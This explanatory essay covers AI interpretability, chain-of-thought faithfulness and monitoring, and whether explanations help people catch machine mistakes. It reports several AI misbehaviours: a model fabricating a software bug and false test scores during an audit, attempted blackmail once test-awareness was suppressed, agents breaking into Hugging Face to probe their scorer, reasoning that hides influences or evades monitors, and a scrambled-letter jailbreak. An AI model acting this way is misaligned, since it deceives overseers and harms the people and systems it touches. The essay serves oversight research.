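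When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the tracing found the same rough estimate and table as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add because that reduced its errors.

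The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. For example, it was active when the model supplied the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995, or 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. A mechanism found in a simple sum thus helped them predict what the model would do in a citation, though an overseer would want many more results like this one.

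### What the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successful diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They published the successes, so the papers are a poor guide to how an average attempt turns out.

A trained researcher usually needed one to two hours to understand a diagram, and longer to test it. An auditor who spent two hours on each of 1,000 loan decisions would need about a working year. At the same one-in-four success rate, she would learn something satisfying about 250 of them, and she couldn't choose which ones.

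One large gap is attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word's position to another's. The method copies the model's attention without explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The diagram showed that the model answered B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had picked out 1945. A few months later, Anthropic researchers addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) by adding attention to the diagrams.

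The "errors" can be just as serious. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for password-stealing software, with the letters scrambled to get past its safeguards. The model refused, but the features captured so little of its activity on the scrambled text that they could not trace the refusal to its source. Someone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to write prompts this odd, so the tool may work worst on the prompts an overseer most needs to examine.

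Researchers outside Anthropic have also used the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### A setback for sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team had meanwhile become less hopeful about sparse autoencoders. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. They compared features from sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's activity, much like the lender's original loan rule. The probe was trained on requests labelled harmful or harmless. It did better than the features, especially on kinds of request that weren't in the training data, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

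This was a fair test of one use of the method, and the result casts some doubt on whether the method finds the model's real features, as it was supposed to. If its list had included a feature for harmful intent, that feature should have detected harmful intent at least as well as a probe, which is a simple weighted sum. But researchers can train a probe only for something they already know to look for. Someone who assumed that the model adds the way children learn at school would not have trained a probe for "near 36 plus near 60".

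### Models built to be readable

OpenAI researchers tried to avoid the problem by training models to be easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced nearly all the connection weights in small language models to zero. Each neuron could then affect only a few others, which left much less to trace.

One of their models could close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. A few neurons detected the opening mark and whether it was single or double. Attention then carried this information to the end of the text, where the model produced the matching mark. The circuit still did the job after the researchers deleted everything outside it, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit. On a set of simple tasks, their models' circuits were about sixteen times smaller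 than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimated that these readable models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, and they had trouble making the models larger while keeping them readable. A lender might accept that much computing for a small model that reads one type of form, but it seems prohibitive for a leading chatbot. The researchers still hope to learn from small readable models what to look for in ordinary ones.

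### Words a model is close to using

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a way to read ordinary models that takes less work, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculated how a small change in a layer's activity would alter the chance of each word in the model's vocabulary coming next or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. Applying this average to the layer's activity at any moment gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say, even if it doesn't say them this time.

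In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was high on the list. When they replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

Gurnee and colleagues then found that the lens typically captures only 6–7% of a concept's internal representation, but that this part has most of the influence on what the model reports. When they swapped only that part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest. They call this small part a workspace, after a theory of consciousness in neuroscience, though they take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

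The workspace also seems to matter for reasoning that the model doesn't write out. Anthropic reports that Claude could still chat normally when its workspace was suppressed, but did worse at complex reasoning. The result also shows a limit of the lens, because fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly bypass the workspace it reads.

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on the blackmail test that Salvaggio discussed, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Leverage" and "scandal" ranked high as the model processed the emails about the affair, and "fake" and "fictional" also ranked high early in the prompt. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test.

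The researchers then suppressed the patterns for about thirty words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 (7%). The behaviour test alone would have made the model look safer than it was. Suppressing thirty patterns might also have disturbed the model in other ways, so reduced recognition of the test may not explain the whole change. In most runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

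Developers have started using such tools in their safety assessments. Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 4.5, released with the model in September 2025, included a similar experiment that suppressed signs of the model recognizing it was being tested. Gurnee and colleagues also examined cases from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a real software bug and decided to invent one. "Panic" ranked high at that point, and "fake" ranked high before the model had written anything about deception. In another, "manipulation" appeared while the model typed false figures into a file of test scores.

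A reader who already knows that the model cheated will find such words striking, whether or not they reveal anything about its decision. A better test is whether the lens can distinguish a model with a known flaw from a normal one. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with a model that other researchers had trained to cheat at programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary programming requests, including one for a program that checks credit card numbers. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked high as it began to answer, while a normal version of the model showed almost none of them. This is better evidence, though the sample is small and the researchers chose the list of suspicious words.

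Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the workspace would be enough to catch a dangerous model. The basic lens can identify only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary, and some of its lists make no sense. A harmful habit could also become so automatic that it bypasses the workspace, as grammar does. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, which is a first step toward outside checking.

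### When several explanations fit

More than one explanation of a model's decision can pass the same tests. Suppose a small network compares an applicant's tax and bank records and flags her file if they disagree about whether she has a job. The network might check whether at least one record shows a job and whether both do, then flag the file if only the first condition is true. Or it might check whether only the tax record shows a job and whether only the bank record does, then flag the file if either condition is true. Both methods give the same answer for all four combinations of records.

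Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logical tasks and kept the networks small enough to test every possible circuit. In a single network, they found dozens of circuits that each reproduced its answers perfectly, and many of those circuits had several valid interpretations. If a network this small has so many explanations, a researcher who finds one good circuit in a language model can't assume it is the only one.

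Spare circuits can also mislead researchers. If the network contains both ways of comparing records and either is enough on its own, a researcher who deletes them one at a time will see no change and conclude that neither matters. She would have to delete both together to see the effect, and in a large model she wouldn't know which pairs to try.

Tests on the substitute model may also fail to show how the original would respond, because the substitute can match the original's answer on a prompt exactly and still react differently when both are changed in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

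Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation of a network if they only want to predict and control it. This is clearly right for the lender's four combinations of records. But the rival explanations may imply different results for untried cases, such as two blank records, and a researcher who needs to know those results has to find a test that distinguishes between the explanations.

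### Can this research show that a model is safe?

In his 2025 essay, Amodei called developers' lack of understanding unprecedented. By 2027, he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model before its release, somewhat as a brain scan might. He described a race between this research and the models' growing abilities. He had some evidence that the approach could work from an Anthropic exercise in which one team trained a hidden flaw into a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

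Nanda argued against relying on this a few weeks later, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Showing that a model isn't deceptive means showing that something is absent, which researchers can't do while their tools leave much of the model unexplained. He doesn't think tests of behaviour will be reliable either, since a capable model might behave well only while being tested. He would combine several imperfect checks, including interpretability.

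If a tool misses most dangerous goals, finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and her tool would find such a goal a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. With a tool that found 95% of such goals, it would fall to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly think their own method could contribute only "a very modest update" to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

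Combining checks helps most if they fail on different models. Two checks that each miss 30% of dangerous models would together miss 9% if their failures were unrelated, but still 30% if both missed the same models. The blackmail experiment gives Nanda's proposal some support. The ordinary behaviour test found no blackmail in 180 runs, and the researchers found the tendency only by changing the model's internal activity.

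Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks mechanistic interpretability is the wrong approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work had produced little of practical use, and cited the setback at Google DeepMind. They think complex systems can't generally be reduced to a few mechanisms that a person can hold in mind. They would rather start by studying the broad patterns of activity that represent ideas such as honesty, and learn to control those patterns.

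The network that adds on circles shows that some networks do reduce to a few mechanisms, but Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that a language model is nothing like it. The work on Haiku partly supports them, because even its successful diagrams left out most of the model. The Jacobian lens lies somewhere between the two approaches. It reads broad patterns without tracing every connection, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, but Gurnee and colleagues still had to suppress or swap particular patterns to find out what those patterns did. The disagreement seems to be more about whether explanations of the parts will ever combine into a full account of the model than about which experiments to run.

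Amodei and Nanda disagree more about what to promise than about what to do, since both want developers to use these tools. A target of detecting "most" problems is also weaker than it sounds. If a tool found 90% of a model's problems, the developer would still have to decide whether to release the model without knowing the other 10%, which might be the best hidden.

Understanding also tends to come after a model's release, as Wiener would have expected. Horvitz and West warned in 2026 of a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people understand about them. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku about five months before it published the tracing, and Sonnet 4.5 about ten months before the paper on the lens. Some of that delay came from inventing the tools. Once researchers have prepared the lens for a model, each reading takes only one simple calculation per layer. A developer could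 therefore use it on the next model before release, but someone would still have to recognise which of the listed words should stop the release.

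## Can an explanation given after the decision be trusted?

Most people who want a reason for a machine's decision can't spend two hours studying a diagram of its circuits, so they usually get an after-the-fact explanation instead. A separate tool may score how much each input affected the decision, or the model may write an explanation in ordinary sentences. An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what actually produced the decision, which nobody can judge from how sensible the explanation sounds.

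### How a scoring tool explains a loan

The best-known scoring tools are LIME and SHAP. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, giving the closest copies the most influence, and the weights in that sum serve as the explanation. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

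The lender's original rule can show how SHAP works. The man in band 1 with five missed payments and twenty years in one house scores 7 and gets his loan. To explain this, someone has to pick a reference applicant, say a woman in band 3 with one missed payment and two years at her address. She scores 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, so she gets a loan too.

SHAP turns her into him by changing one fact at a time and recording what happens to the decision. If her income changes first, the score falls to 1 and the rule refuses the loan, so income gets −1. Changing the missed payments next makes no difference, because the rule has already refused. Changing the years at the address then brings the loan back, so years get +1. Another order would divide the credit differently, and SHAP averages over all six:

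| Order of changes | Income band | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, missed, years | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Income, years, missed | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Missed, income, years | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Missed, years, income | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Years, income, missed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Years, missed, income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

This is a good explanation because an auditor who saw +0.67 beside "years at address" would probably notice the flaw that the lender missed. She could use the same method on a network, since it needs only the network's answers. With many facts there are too many combinations to try, so practical versions of SHAP use samples or shortcuts.

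But the scores depend on the reference applicant. If the woman had also lived in her house for twenty years, none of the changes would have lost her the loan, and all three scores would be zero. The auditor would then see nothing odd about the man's case. In practice people average over many reference applicants, which is less arbitrary, but somebody still has to choose those applicants.

### How the scores can mislead

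An early study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested maps that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image network. The researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that reflected the network's learning should have changed a great deal. Some methods passed this test, but others still produced nearly the same map, because they were mostly picking out edges in the picture. Those maps had looked convincing because people expect a network that recognises birds to rely on a bird's outline.

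Two years later, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model's dishonest owner could fool LIME and SHAP. Both tools run the model on artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. The researchers built a classifier that judged real people by race but ignored race in the artificial cases, and the tools often gave a harmless fact as the main reason for its decisions.

The scores can be uninformative even when the method is sound and the lender is honest. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP is. *Complete* means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for the reference. *Linear* means that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores. Two models as flexible as neural networks can respond in opposite ways to a small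 change in an applicant's circumstances, and such a method can still produce exactly the same scores for her from both.

The problem arises even with one input. Suppose two networks both give the reference applicant, in income band 2, a score of 4, and both give a woman in band 4 a score of 8. If the two people differ only in income, income gets +4 in both networks. In one network the score rises by 2 with every band, so she would score 10 in band 5. In the other it peaks at 10 in band 3 and then falls by 2 a band, so she would score 6. The +4 alone is therefore not enough to work out whether a pay rise would help her.

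The loan officer would do better to rerun the network with her income set to band 5, and to use the scores only to decide which changes to try.

Related inputs cause another problem. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together among the lender's customers. Two networks trained on the same accounts could then be equally accurate even if one relies mostly on income and the other mostly on rent. A faithful ranking of inputs by importance would put income first for one network and rent first for the other. Using the same ranking for both would therefore be wrong about at least one of them, unless it left income and rent unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are related in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable across equally good models and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of inputs).

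If the lender retrains its network next month, an applicant whose finances haven't changed may get a different main reason for the decision. Each reason could still be accurate for the network that made that decision. She would be wrong only if she took a reason such as her rent as a fact about lending in general, and spent a year trying to change her rent.

### When a model gives its own reasons

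Language models can explain themselves in sentences, which are much easier to read than scores. Many now write a *chain of thought*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. People may read this text as a record of the decision, though it may not be one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that build chains of thought into a model or dataset also use them to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did so.

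The text may not be such a record. A model's input includes the text it has written so far, so the chain of thought can help produce the answer. But the model's layers may compute an answer before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning then only leads up to that answer. Training for correct answers also does little to make a model describe its own calculations accurately. As we have seen, Claude described carrying the 1 when it had added by another method.

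In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this by planting a bias in the prompt, such as sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the method compares similar cases that differ only in the biasing feature. If the feature changes the answers but never appears in the chains of thought, the chains of thought omit a cause of the answers.

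Researchers at Anthropic ran a larger version in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left it out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. In a separate test, models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

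*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on twelve newer or openly available models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, which was always wrong. The chains of thought acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases. The rate varied by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

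How often the models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged it 79% of the time when it was an answer key supposedly obtained without authorisation, but only 36% of the time when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. An overseer might prefer this to the reverse, since a stolen answer key is more alarming, but subtler influences are probably more common in ordinary use.

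These studies all found that models leave out some of what influences them, but they don't give a reliable figure for how often. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's test and 75% of the time in Young's. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59%, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young suggests that his figure was higher because his hints were more explicit, his judge had a broader definition of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model. When he scored his own results by a second method, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%, and he had no set of human judgements to settle which was right.

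People who see only the final answer learn much less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87% of the models' chains of thought but only 29% of their answers. For one of OpenAI's models, the figures were 93% and zero. He thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the gap may be partly because short answers to multiple-choice questions leave out nearly everything.

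Planted hints are artificial, and a model might explain its answers more faithfully without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to standard questions without hints. If a model answers yes both to "Is this river longer than that one?" and to the same question with the rivers swapped, and supports each answer with a different argument, then at least one of those arguments didn't determine its answer. Reasoning models still gave contradictory answers like these, though less often than other models.

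### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

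Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choices. Instead, they infer the cause from common beliefs about why people make such choices. Shoppers may say they chose a pair of stockings for its quality, for example, because that is a commonly accepted reason for choosing stockings. A model that has learned from people's explanations could make much the same mistake by giving the reason that people usually give.

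The shoppers may have given a true reason. A pair's position might have made its knit seem finer, and they might then have chosen it for the knit. A hint could likewise lead a model to give more weight to an argument for answer C, and the model could then write out that argument and leave out the hint. Its explanation would be more incomplete than false. That distinction matters little to an overseer who needs to know whether the model would have chosen C without the hint, but she can find out by removing the hint and running the model again, which nobody can do with a shopper who has already seen the stockings.

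### Why overseers read chains of thought anyway

A chain of thought can leave things out and still be useful, especially if the model couldn't have done the task without writing out its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues make the best case for this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Their co-authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations that often compete or disagree.

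Korbak and colleagues base their argument on how most language models are built. A model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can do before writing something down. If a task needs more steps, the model must write out some intermediate results. Similarly, most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers because they can't hold all the partial results in their heads. Korbak and colleagues think the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, such as long-planned sabotage, are likely to need this much reasoning. Models also tend to write out reasoning even when they don't need to, and monitors have caught some models misbehaving by reading lines as blunt as "Let's hack".

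Other experiments fit the idea that the written reasoning matters more when the task requires it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether each written step is necessary to reach the answer. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. The paper calls the unnecessary steps decorative, but one of the tasks was to decide whether a review is favourable, which few people would need written steps to do. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of a chain of thought to the difficulty of the task.

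*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests the argument more directly. METR first repeated an earlier Anthropic hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same result within the margin of error. It then made the hints harder. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002, which comes to 4,056. The models couldn't use such hints without writing out their reasoning.

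The researchers counted a chain of thought as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. A model could therefore give a false account of how it got its answer and still pass, provided it wrote out those steps. In 21,272 runs with clues that models had to work out in writing, the researchers found only three that plausibly failed. Models still often didn't *mention* the clue, so the result depends on accepting the written steps alone as faithful. But an overseer who can see a model working through a clue doesn't also need the model to mention it.

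Another model then read the chains of thought without seeing the clues and judged whether the model that wrote each one had used a clue. It recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. These figures are good, but the test was easier than real oversight. The models couldn't solve the problems without a clue, so a correct answer that didn't mention one would have left an obvious gap in the working. When misbehaviour is rare, most alarms would also be false. If one run in 1,000 were bad, a monitor with these error rates would flag about 3,900 of every 100,000 runs, and only about 99 of those would be bad.

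### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much messier case for investigators. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had tasks that couldn't be done as instructed. Someone who saw only their actions might reasonably have concluded that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, which pointed to a different main motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the passwords the test required. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any password they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its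 busiest hour. The analysis found that 97 of them wanted the scorer's code, information about it or access to it. Most also hoped to find solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had got the passwords. OpenAI wasn't checking this, so they could have passed just by submitting them. Investigators could hardly have discovered this belief from the break-in alone. It matters for preventing another break-in, because hiding the answers better would not have corrected it.

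METR didn't test whether the reasons in the transcripts caused the attack, but the agents' behaviour is evidence that they did. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for other agents. An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's machines were connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of time.

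The investigators used AI agents to do much of their reading and to label the motives of the agents under investigation, and had no time to check the labels in detail. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. About 7% of the transcripts also contained some false records of what the agents under investigation had done. Those agents showed no similar interest in changing their chains of thought, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train on them. The chains of thought were therefore a fairly candid source, but the investigators relied on a less reliable model for much of the reading.

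### GPT-6 Astra writes down less

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model's written reasoning might not remain a useful source. If developers train a model to write reasoning that looks good, it may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. Even training only for correct answers could make the reasoning harder to read as English. New designs might also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

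OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that monitorability had fallen between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines *monitorability* as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. The card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Models can sometimes evade such monitoring, as Astra did in some tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra encodes hidden reasoning in ordinary text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text.

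OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or it may have written down less, so that the monitor caught less of its misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved 100 times, for example, and the monitor caught 90 cases with the older model and 45 with Astra, the flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. OpenAI's other evidence includes tests of whether Astra stays within its authorised scope, which avoid this problem if they are based on what the model does instead of what it writes. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

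Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes some safety researchers' alarm at Astra's reported use of a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times before producing each token. A model built this way can take more steps in a row without writing anything, which weakens the main reason for expecting its reasoning to appear in what it writes. The researchers feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, though they didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

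Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Companies may struggle to agree on such a standard if the looped design is as efficient as reported, because a company that kept its models' reasoning in writing might have to pay more for the same answers.

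## Do explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes?

Suppose the lender's loan officer gets a faithful explanation with each of the network's decisions. His job is to approve the correct decisions and override the mistakes, so an explanation helps only if it makes him better at telling the two apart. If it just makes him agree more often, he'll let more mistakes through, even though he may feel better informed. Researchers call the habit of accepting a machine's wrong answers *overreliance*.

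### One bedroom and three bathrooms

An explanation can hardly be more faithful than the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate what flats in New York had sold for, with help from a formula much like the loan rule. Some people could see its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the price it predicted. Everyone got the same flats and the same predictions. (The researchers also varied whether the formula used two facts about a flat or eight.)

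The four experiments involved 3,800 people in all. In the first two, the people who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its next prediction. But they didn't follow it any more closely than the other participants did on ordinary flats, where its estimates were better than their own.

The researchers made up the last flat, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, though hardly anyone would pay that much for them in a home for one or two people. People who could see the weights, including the one responsible for this mistake, corrected it less than people who couldn't.

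Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat. Their other two experiments fit this. When people estimated every price before they saw the formula, seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the last experiment, some people saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the formula more, and seeing the weights made no clear difference to them either.

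Transparency did help the researchers, who invented the troublesome flat by reading the formula and working out where it would go wrong. But they had plenty of time and were looking for mistakes, whereas the participants were paid $1 to $2.50 to price one flat after another.

### Agreeing with right and wrong answers alike

Several earlier experiments had found that people did better when an AI explained itself. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would improve their results. In one of them, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

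Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people. One task was to judge whether a beer review was favourable. People working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, more than either alone. When the researchers also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, people got 88%, a difference that could be due to chance.

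That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and a set of logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the reviews, the researchers also tried explanations chosen by a person, which did no better. On book reviews, however, explanations helped a little when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help, so they may have learned to distrust it.

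Explanations written by a language model have similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), they made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not make people more accurate. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at following it when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

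*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a slightly better result. With explanations, people followed correct advice more often, and the rate at which they overrode wrong advice did not change significantly (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). If the system were rarely wrong, this would improve a company's overall results. But an overseer appointed to catch the wrong answers would still miss about six in ten.

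Even experts may miss a machine's mistakes when given explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with advice from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the biased AI came with explanations and, according to the original study, by 11.3 points when it didn't. The explanations may have helped slightly, or the difference may be due to chance, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

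### Why people go along with the machine

Psychologists were studying *automation bias*, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking, long before language models. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students with an automated aid that warned them of most problems missed about 41% of the events it did not flag. Students without the aid missed about 3% of the same events, although both groups had the same gauges.

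People sometimes have good reason to rely on a machine like this. If the lender's network is wrong about one applicant in fifty and a proper check takes ten minutes, the loan officer spends more than eight hours checking for each mistake he finds. His manager will notice the time he spends but may never hear about the mistake.

Explanations can also make people think they understand more than they do. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices work, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell because people discovered gaps while writing. The illusion was weaker for plain facts and for procedures such as baking a cake. People seem to mistake being able to picture a device's parts for knowing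 how the parts work together.

Reading a tidy explanation could easily produce the same feeling. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions and a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. People rated how well each answer was justified on a scale from 1 to 7. Bare answers scored about 2.7, while answers with an explanation scored about 5.5, whether they were right or wrong. Explanations also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. If Rozenblit and Keil are right, the lender might do better to have its officer write an explanation than to give him one.

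### Explanations that people can check

Kim and colleagues also tested whether it helped to give people links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the correct answer:

| What people saw | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

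The figures in the last column are low partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong without help. Sources were the only addition that clearly helped people reject wrong answers, presumably because people could compare the answer with something the chatbot hadn't written. But 189 of the 308 people never opened a source, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit.

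Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 16.7% when it didn't. Training a model to write more consistent explanations might therefore remove one of the few clues users have, unless its answers improve too.

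The design that gives the best average results depends on how often the machine is wrong. In the experiment, where the chatbot was wrong half the time, people did slightly better with sources alone than with sources and an explanation (52.6% against 51.5%). If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would do better with both (77% against 71%), even though they would catch fewer of its mistakes than with sources alone.

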